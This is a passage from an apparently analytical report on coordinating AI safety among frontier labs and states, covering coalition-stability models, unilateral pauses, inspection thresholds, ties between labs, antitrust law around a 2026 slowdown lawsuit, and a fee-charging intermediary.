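All ten developers join only when cooperation is barely worthwhile. When contributions are very valuable, an agreement among three is enough to benefit its members, and the other seven can benefit without joining. *A Theory of International Co-operation* proves a similar result and concludes that for some problems even three countries are too many for all to cooperate, while for others 200 are not.

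The members could threaten to end the agreement if anyone left, as in the repeated games described earlier. Barrett's second model allows repeated play but requires that the members would not all prefer to drop the punishment once it had begun, which rules out many threats. For example, if nine countries would be better off continuing without the tenth, the tenth has little reason to believe they will end the agreement.

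Frontier AI has few developers, which makes cooperation easier. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concludes that a few countries should be able to gain a lot by cooperating, though success is not assured. It cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success with just four members. Under the original 1911 treaty, countries that gave up hunting seals at sea received a share of the skins that others took on land. A developer that is behind in the AI race may similarly want compensation if it stops trying to catch up.

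### Clubs that penalise outsiders

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed changing the payoffs for outsiders. Members of a climate club would cut their emissions and put a tariff on imports from every country that did not join. In Nordhaus's simulations, agreements without penalties were stable only if they required very little, but small trade penalties produced a large, stable club that made deep cuts.

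In the four-player game, a penalty of more than 12 would make the fourth player join. Each of the other three gains 8 when it joins, so they could accept some loss to impose the penalty. Unlike a fine from a regulator, this penalty doesn't need the outsider's consent, only that the members control something the outsider wants.

An AI club could control advanced chips, cloud computing and access to its members' markets. American export controls could serve as the club's penalty if they exempted developers that accepted its safety rules, but the controls would become less effective as China made better chips of its own. A club made up only of American labs would have much less to withhold from outsiders.

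### One restrained lab

One lab holding back alone is the smallest possible partial agreement. In Gan's model of competing labs, even a near-total halt by one of three labs achieves only 27% of the benefit of a common rule, and milder restraint achieves a similar share. If one lab cuts its research from 50% to 10% of its computing, its rivals settle at 46% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. If all three cut to 10%, the chance falls to 52%.

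When one lab slows slightly, its rivals may speed up. Gan finds that they slow too only if the winner's prize exceeds *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab is worth without it, where *N* is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times that worth, and with four, more than eight times. Slowing slightly is therefore more likely to backfire when more labs are racing, unless the rivals are already going as fast as they can.

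### One restrained country

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by contrast, models two countries and finds that the leader can achieve almost the whole benefit of a joint pause by pausing alone. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion (what it learns from the leader). The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race, 27% if both pause for 12 months while continuing their safety research, and 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months.

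The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap with a leader that has stopped, largely because of diffusion. Learning from the leader provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start, so the follower slows down as it has less left to learn. In Gan's model of competing labs, by contrast, each lab advances entirely through its own research.

Gan derives the 81% by assuming a six-month lead and 12 months to catch up, not by measuring it. In a simpler version of the calculation with the same catch-up time, diffusion provides 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

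The large fall in risk also depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI defensively. Under that assumption, a mutual pause of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%. If the follower's own takeoff still has to run its course, the chance is 79%.

A lone pause also has a time limit, because the follower overtakes the leader after 12 months. Gan finds that two domestic rules can make the world less safe even if the leader never pauses: a monthly ceiling on risk and a required lag in the models that labs use for research. Both lower the danger from the leader's own labs, but they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up and have very capable AI but less safety knowledge. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days resembles such a lag, so its effect may depend on what China does.

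A mutual pause removes the fear of being overtaken openly, but each country could still restart in secret. The payoffs in Gan's example are 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 1.0 for a race and 3.2 for cheating without an answer from the other side. If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and a discovery is useful only within *w* months, compliance is worthwhile when

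*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/*w* = 0.383/*w*.

At first the leader has 12 months to respond before a cheating follower catches up, and a 32% chance of discovering the cheating within that time is enough to sustain the agreement. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret restart would catch up faster the later it began. The leader's time to respond falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. Inspections therefore have to become more frequent, and after about 19 months they cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of inspections extends this limit to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

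If the follower country had as much computing power as the leader, it would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### Who is essential

Barrett's model of stable agreements predicts how many players will join but not which ones matter, because all the players are alike. In *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, Elliott and Golub (2019) study players whose efforts benefit some players more than others. Their opening example is three towns that pollute one another by wind and river. Each town can cut its pollution at a cost, but it benefits only from cuts made by towns upwind or upstream.

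Elliott and Golub record these gains in a benefits matrix, which has a row and a column for each player. Each entry is the amount one player gains from a unit of another's effort, measured in units of the first player's own effort. An entry of 0.9 means that the first player would contribute at most 0.9 units of effort in return for one unit from the other.

An exchange of effort can benefit everyone if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue is the highest return per unit of cost that all the players can receive at once if they contribute in the right proportions. If it is 1 or less, no set of contributions makes one player better off without making another worse off.

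Suppose two strong labs benefit each other at 0.9. Each gets back only 0.9 for every unit it spends, so they have no deal to make. Now add a weaker lab linked to each of them at 0.3 in both directions. If *z* is the weaker lab's effort for each unit from a strong one, equal returns of *λ* for all three require

*λ* = 0.9 + 0.3*z* and *λz* = 0.3 + 0.3.

The solution is *λ* = 1.07, with *z* = 0.56. Each strong lab spends 1 and receives 0.9 from the other strong lab and 0.17 from the weaker one. The weaker lab spends 0.56 and receives 0.6. All three gain, but without the weaker lab *λ* falls back to 0.9 and no deal benefits both strong labs. Elliott and Golub call such a player essential. Both strong labs are essential too, since *λ* would be only 0.3 if either were paired with the weaker lab alone.

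The player that helps the others least can still be essential. In Elliott and Golub's four-player example, that player is the only essential one because every cycle of favours passes through it. A cycle is a chain in which each player helps the next and the last helps the first. Without a cycle, at least one player gives help and gets none back.

In the four-player token game, by contrast, no single player is essential. Giving a token lowers the giver's payoff by 0.6 and raises each other player's by 0.4, so every entry is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The largest eigenvalue is 0.67 for two players, 1.33 for three and 2 for four. Any three players can make a worthwhile agreement without the fourth, as the stable group of three did above.

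### American labs, Chinese labs and open weights

Nobody has measured these entries for AI developers, but a hypothetical example shows when an agreement would need more members. Suppose the entry for each pair of three American labs is 0.6. The value is then 1.2, so the labs can gain by holding back together. If Chinese labs then take some of their customers, and this raises the American labs' cost of restraint by 25%, each entry falls to 0.48 and the value to 0.96, and the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

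If a Chinese lab joined and exchanged benefits of only 0.2 with each American lab, the value would return to 1.07, even if this did not reduce the American labs' costs. An American agreement can therefore depend on China taking part, even if China is not an equal partner. But if competition from China raised the cost of restraint by only 10%, the value among the American labs would be 1.09 and they could proceed without China.

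Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, cannot recall a model once it is public, so their restraint may be worth a lot to others. Yet they may gain little from others' restraint, especially if they improve their models by learning from those of the leading labs. Suppose such a maker's restraint is worth 0.6 to each of the two strong labs in the earlier example, but each lab's restraint is worth only 0.05 to the maker. The largest eigenvalue for the three is then 0.96, which is below 1, so an exchange of restraint alone cannot benefit all of them.

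The two labs could solve this by paying the maker for its restraint. Each unit costs the maker 1 and is worth 1.2 to the two labs together, so they would still gain after covering its cost. They might offer computing power, or their governments might offer access to chips. However, China alone has dozens of developers. Every new maker could ask for the same payment, and any that refused the deal could still publish a dangerous model.

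### Starting small

The case for starting with a few labs or countries is that they can agree on more and monitor one another more easily, and that others may join later. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds that an agreement can start small and grow large, provided its members cooperate only partially. It describes a choice between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lasting and broad ones that are shallow. The White House Accord is closer to the shallow kind, since it brought in six companies by asking none of them to slow down.

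The main objection is that outsiders undo whatever the members achieve. They can overtake the members, win their customers and, with fewer precautions, cause the catastrophe the members are trying to prevent. This objection is strongest against long pauses and has little force against sharing safety methods or admitting auditors, which barely reduce a lab's lead.

When a safety commitment slows its members' development, its effect depends largely on where outsiders' progress comes from. If Chinese labs and open-weight makers learn most of what they know from frontier American labs, slowing those labs slows them too, and a small agreement achieves far more than its membership suggests. If outsiders would have made most of that progress anyway, members can delay for roughly the length of their current lead before outsiders catch up. By Amodei's estimate of that lead, American labs could agree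 among themselves to a delay of a few months, but a two-year pause would require Chinese developers to take part.

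## The ties that link labs and states in 2026

Labs and states are already linked in many ways that a safety agreement could build on. Rival labs buy chips from the same suppliers, have some shareholders in common and hire one another's staff, and a few have tested one another's models. Such ties can help an agreement by letting a developer observe a rival, giving someone the power to sanction that rival, creating gains that both sides share, or spreading good practice through imitation.

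### Shared owners and suppliers

Several large technology companies own parts of competing labs. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the two companies renegotiated their partnership in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia, which already owned shares in OpenAI, announced that it would invest up to $10 billion. Google, which competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind, owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024.

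In theory, shared ownership could remove much of the reason to race. An investor with 10% of each of two labs doesn't care which of them wins a prize, but loses both stakes if a disaster destroys the labs. In Gan's model of three competing labs, an investor with equal stakes in all three would accept a month's delay in return for a 0.25% reduction in hazard, while each lab on its own would require an 8.3% reduction.

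The actual stakes are too unequal to have this effect. At Anthropic's reported valuation at the time, about $350 billion, Microsoft's $5 billion would buy about 1.4% of the company. If a prize worth 100 went to OpenAI, Microsoft's share would be worth 27, compared with 1.4 if it went to Anthropic. Google has a similar bias, since it owns all of Google DeepMind, and its Anthropic shares came without votes or a board seat. Nvidia sells chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic and would lose sales if they slowed down.

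Suppliers have more direct power over labs than shareholders do. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print them even more completely. Both are hubs that nearly every frontier developer depends on. But neither can take back a chip once a lab has it, or easily tell what the lab is training with it.

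Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could enforce a safety rule more easily because they can measure how much computing a lab uses and cut off its service immediately. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that partnerships with AI developers could also give cloud companies access to sensitive technical information.

But cloud companies have good reasons not to use this power. Under the November 2025 deal, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. If Microsoft cut Anthropic off over a safety breach, it would risk losing those sales, and Anthropic could move the work to Amazon or Google, which also supply it. A joint refusal by all three would be much more effective but might break antitrust law.

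A government could solve both problems by requiring every cloud company to refuse service to a lab that broke a specified rule. Someone independent would have to decide when a lab had broken the rule, because Google and Amazon also build models and would gain if a competitor lost its computing power.

Staff also carry knowledge between labs. Amodei and his co-founders worked at OpenAI before starting Anthropic, and Shengjia Zhao left OpenAI in 2025 and became Meta's chief scientist. People who change jobs can bring safety methods, but they also bring knowledge of how to build more capable models, which is the main reason labs compete for them. Staff movement may therefore narrow a leading lab's advantage faster than it spreads caution.

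### Safety work between rival labs

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that supports independent safety research. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list includes neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese lab. In March 2025 the forum announced a voluntary agreement among members to share information. Very few details of that agreement are public, so outsiders can't judge whether a member reports its failures promptly.

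In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, so the exercise could not reveal secret development.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic began working together on safety in the summer of 2026. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, disclosed the collaboration in September, several weeks after it began. Lehane compared it to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. Airlines have a strong shared interest in safety, because one company's crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. Regulators can also ground their planes. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told ABC News that people don't tolerate airline crashes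 but "do tolerate significant AI failures".

Labs can also copy one another without any formal arrangement. When Amodei promised to give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Hosting evaluators reduces a lab's privacy somewhat but slows its work little, so it is easier to copy than a pause.

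### Links between governments

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step gave either country a way to inspect the other's labs. American export controls put pressure on Chinese labs but give Washington little information about how carefully those labs work.

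In September 2026, Amodei proposed a limit on how fast models may build their own successors, and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. The limit would be harder to verify than a missile cap, because satellites could count launchers but cannot measure how quickly a lab is improving its models.

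Governments on friendlier terms share more. Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes to develop common ways of testing models, and it first met in November 2024. The United States and Britain were founding members, but China was not. The American and British governments could assess Kimi K3 without Chinese consent only because Moonshot had published the model's weights.

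Britain wants an agreement with wider membership. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could create an observation link that the institutes' network lacks. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could insist on weaker terms.

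| Tie | Who is linked | What it carries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rivalry | All frontier labs | Imitation, and observation of released models | Reveals little about models in training |
| Shared investors | Microsoft and Nvidia with OpenAI and Anthropic; Google with Anthropic | Shared gains | Unequal stakes and little control |
| Chip makers | TSMC, ASML and Nvidia with nearly all labs | Sanction | They can't take chips back, and they profit from the race |
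| Cloud companies | Amazon, Google and Microsoft with the labs they supply | Observation and sanction | A lab can switch supplier |
| Staff movement | Labs that hire from one another | Imitation | Spreads capabilities as well as caution |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six American companies | Observation and shared gains | Voluntary, with few public details |
| Joint testing in 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Observation | Covered only public models |
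| Safety collaboration in 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Shared gains | Exposed to antitrust claims |
| Talks between governments | United States and China | Some shared gains | No inspection |
| Export controls | United States with Chinese labs | Sanction | Penalises careful and careless labs alike |
| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Observation and imitation | China is not a founding member |
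| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 members | Observation, if they agree to it | Not yet negotiated |

Most of these ties let one party observe another or give both a shared gain, and only suppliers and the American government can impose a serious sanction. No tie in the table lets one lab check how fast another is currently progressing.

### From the July letter to the September lawsuit

By June 2026, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

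On July 28, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, Zhao and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so some of them could influence the pace of their own companies.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as calling the Hugging Face breach the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He also said that labs might have to pace development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown.

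In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about the threat to humanity. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12. Berkowitz records how other lab leaders responded that day. Within about an hour, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that labs needed to pace the frontier, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

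Amodei wrote that government support would help labs coordinate, and that they needed a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. Lehane disclosed the collaboration with Google DeepMind and Anthropic the day after that.

On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They want a jury trial, an order against the alleged agreement, and triple damages.

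The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports instead of leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and they argue that his request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

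The obvious weakness of the case is that the executives agreed everyone should slow down but did not promise to do so, and they named no speed, date or penalty. Even so, the suit could make cooperation harder. Public statements are an easy way for labs to build the trust that a stag hunt requires. If lawyers now advise executives to keep quiet, each lab will know less about what the others intend.

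### What antitrust law permits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", without considering the companies' reasons, and an agreement between labs to delay new models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

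The risk depends on how labs arrange a pause. Felstead assesses four designs that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, all of which begin with tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Design | What makes a lab pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | High, with possible per se illegality |
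| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all the labs use | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None |

Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties for cheating all make a pause more likely to last, but also make it easier to prove that the labs have an agreement.

Labs might avoid this problem by responding to what they see each other do. American courts have refused to treat companies' parallel behaviour as illegal when each company is only responding to its rivals. Two labs could follow Fudenberg and Koh's model without a contract, each holding back for as long as it saw the other do so. If evaluators inside each lab published regular reports on its pace, the labs could watch one another without exchanging information directly. But the more closely the labs worked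 together to design such a system, the more it would look like an agreement.

Most other safety cooperation carries less legal risk. Felstead expects courts to uphold joint testing and the sharing of incident reports in most cases. A 1993 law on research ventures guarantees that courts will judge joint research under contract by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, so a pause might not qualify.

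Until December 2024, Justice Department and FTC guidelines also protected some small collaborations. Partners were generally safe if they held no more than 20% of a market, or if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. A group of leading labs would have struggled to meet either test. Labs can watch one another more easily when there are few of them, but any agreement between them is also more suspect. The agencies have since asked the public about replacing the guidelines, which they withdrew that December.

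### Whether labs need an exemption

The case for an exemption rests mainly on uncertainty. Even if labs would probably win in court, they might pass up useful cooperation to avoid years of litigation. Guidance from federal agencies would only partly reassure them, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers in the *Buist* case.

Suppose that 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown cost them a tenth of that value for one year. Their loss would be $480 million, and triple damages would be $1.44 billion, nearly as much as the largest fine the EU could impose on a lab with $50 billion in revenue. The same lab could therefore face similar penalties in America for slowing down with its rivals and in Europe for being careless. If it put the chance of losing at 10%, though, its expected cost would be $144 million, or about a day's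 revenue. A court order stopping the cooperation would matter more than the damages, which alone would not deter a lab already willing to give up six weeks.

Opponents doubt the companies' motives. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, though he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call the request a ruse. The Trump administration has called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to a Law360 headline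 (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Antitrust specialists are also sceptical, but for different reasons. Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that if agencies accepted safety as a reason to limit competition, companies would ask them to accept many other social goals. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public. The Chamber, a business group, chose the experts itself, so their answers don't measure opinion across the profession. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate implies.

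Much of the disagreement depends on what an exemption would cover. Amodei asked for a waiver for conversations, whereas Law360 describes AI companies as seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a much narrower exemption for sharing information about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had got it into the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. Congress had not enacted it when the subscribers sued. A 2015 law already gives companies similar protection when they share information about cyber threats.

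The narrow version is easier to justify because labs that warn one another about an attack can keep competing on everything else. An exemption for slowing down would let a few companies decide how much competition the public gets. Congress could instead require a pause when a model reached a specified level of danger. Labs that paused would then be following terms set by elected officials, not conspiring.

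### How cooperation can harm outsiders

Most of the models described earlier treat cooperation as good because it benefits the players, but it can harm others. Companies that compete on price are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each gains by undercutting the others, although all would earn more if they kept prices high. That cooperation would hurt customers, and antitrust law exists largely to prevent it.

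Slowing AI development could help outsiders or hurt them. In the example above, subscribers lose $480 million. The takeover of the internet that Amodei fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $200 billion, lowering the chance of such an attack by 0.24 percentage points would offset the subscribers' loss. This calculation leaves out larger harms and benefits. A slowdown could delay medical advances for people who have never bought a subscription, while a less dangerous model could save lives as well as money. The labs have no reason to count all of these effects when they choose their pace.

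Smaller AI companies could also suffer if the leading labs agreed on safety standards that only those labs could afford. A post written on Anthropic's behalf in August 2026, which The Code archived, answers that the company tries to design rules that slow frontier labs and favour smaller competitors. It cites California's Senate Bill 53, which exempts companies below $500 million, and says Anthropic prefers pacing that restrains only the best models.

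Such a rule would address much of the criticism about moats, but it would also bring followers closer to the leaders. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model requires this narrower gap, while Askell and colleagues expect restraint to be harder between close rivals. The rule would therefore have to apply to the followers as soon as they caught up.

### A paid intermediary between labs

Two labs that want to share resources have to work out what each can offer, protect their secrets, write a contract and check that the other keeps to it. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes an intermediary that would do this work for them. It would help pairs of labs share computing power, data and research findings, and would spend the fee it charged for each deal on alignment research. Labs would take part voluntarily, so the intermediary would need no legal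 power over them.

The fee exists because cooperation can make the race more dangerous. Kapelko uses Tan's model, in which a developer deploys AGI once its project is valuable enough. A deal that makes both partners' projects more valuable therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for safety research.

For example, suppose that after *t* years of safety research the chance that an AGI is unsafe is *e*^(−0.5*t*), and that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100. If the labs deploy after four years, the expected loss is 13.5. If a deal lets them deploy after three years, the expected loss rises by 8.8 to 22.3, though both partners may be pleased with the deal.

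Kapelko would set the fee equal to the harm that the deal causes, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. The formula multiplies the time saved by the rate at which waiting reduces the expected loss, which gives 6.8 here. This is only 77% of the added loss, because waiting would have removed more danger in the fourth year than the formula assumes. The approximation is closer for deals that save less time.

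If the partners gain 20 in total from the deal, each keeps 6.6 after they split the fee. Once they know each other, they could arrange the next deal privately and save 3.4 each. Kapelko would deter this by excluding them from future deals. If there is one deal per period, the threat works as long as a lab values the next period at more than 34% of the present one. The labs must also still need the intermediary's help, and the race must not be about to end.

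A more serious limit of a voluntary fee is that labs can avoid it by cooperating without the intermediary. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000 instead of 100, the fee rises to 68, more than the partners gain. The deal should not happen, and it won't if labs need the intermediary to cooperate. But if they could arrange it themselves for 15, they would still gain 5 and pay nothing for the danger. The intermediary can never charge more than labs would spend to bypass it, so its fee falls furthest short when the danger is greatest. A government could make the fee compulsory, but Kapelko's plan is meant for a world without an authority that can do this.

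The research the fees pay for could also speed up the race, since understanding models better may help labs build more capable ones. Kapelko finds that if too much of the money has this effect, more deals cannot make up for it. Even if none of it does, doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed to close Tan's suicide region by only about 29% when safety research starts out slow.

Kapelko assumes that labs rarely cooperate directly because it costs too much. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have worked together on safety without a paid intermediary, so the cost may be lower for safety work than for deals that share valuable technology. Kapelko's warning can still apply to safety work. If two labs share model testing and each saves 2% of its computing, they can use that 2% for more safety research or to build the next model sooner. A joint testing agreement could prevent them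 from using it to speed up the next model by committing both labs to use the saved computing for safety.
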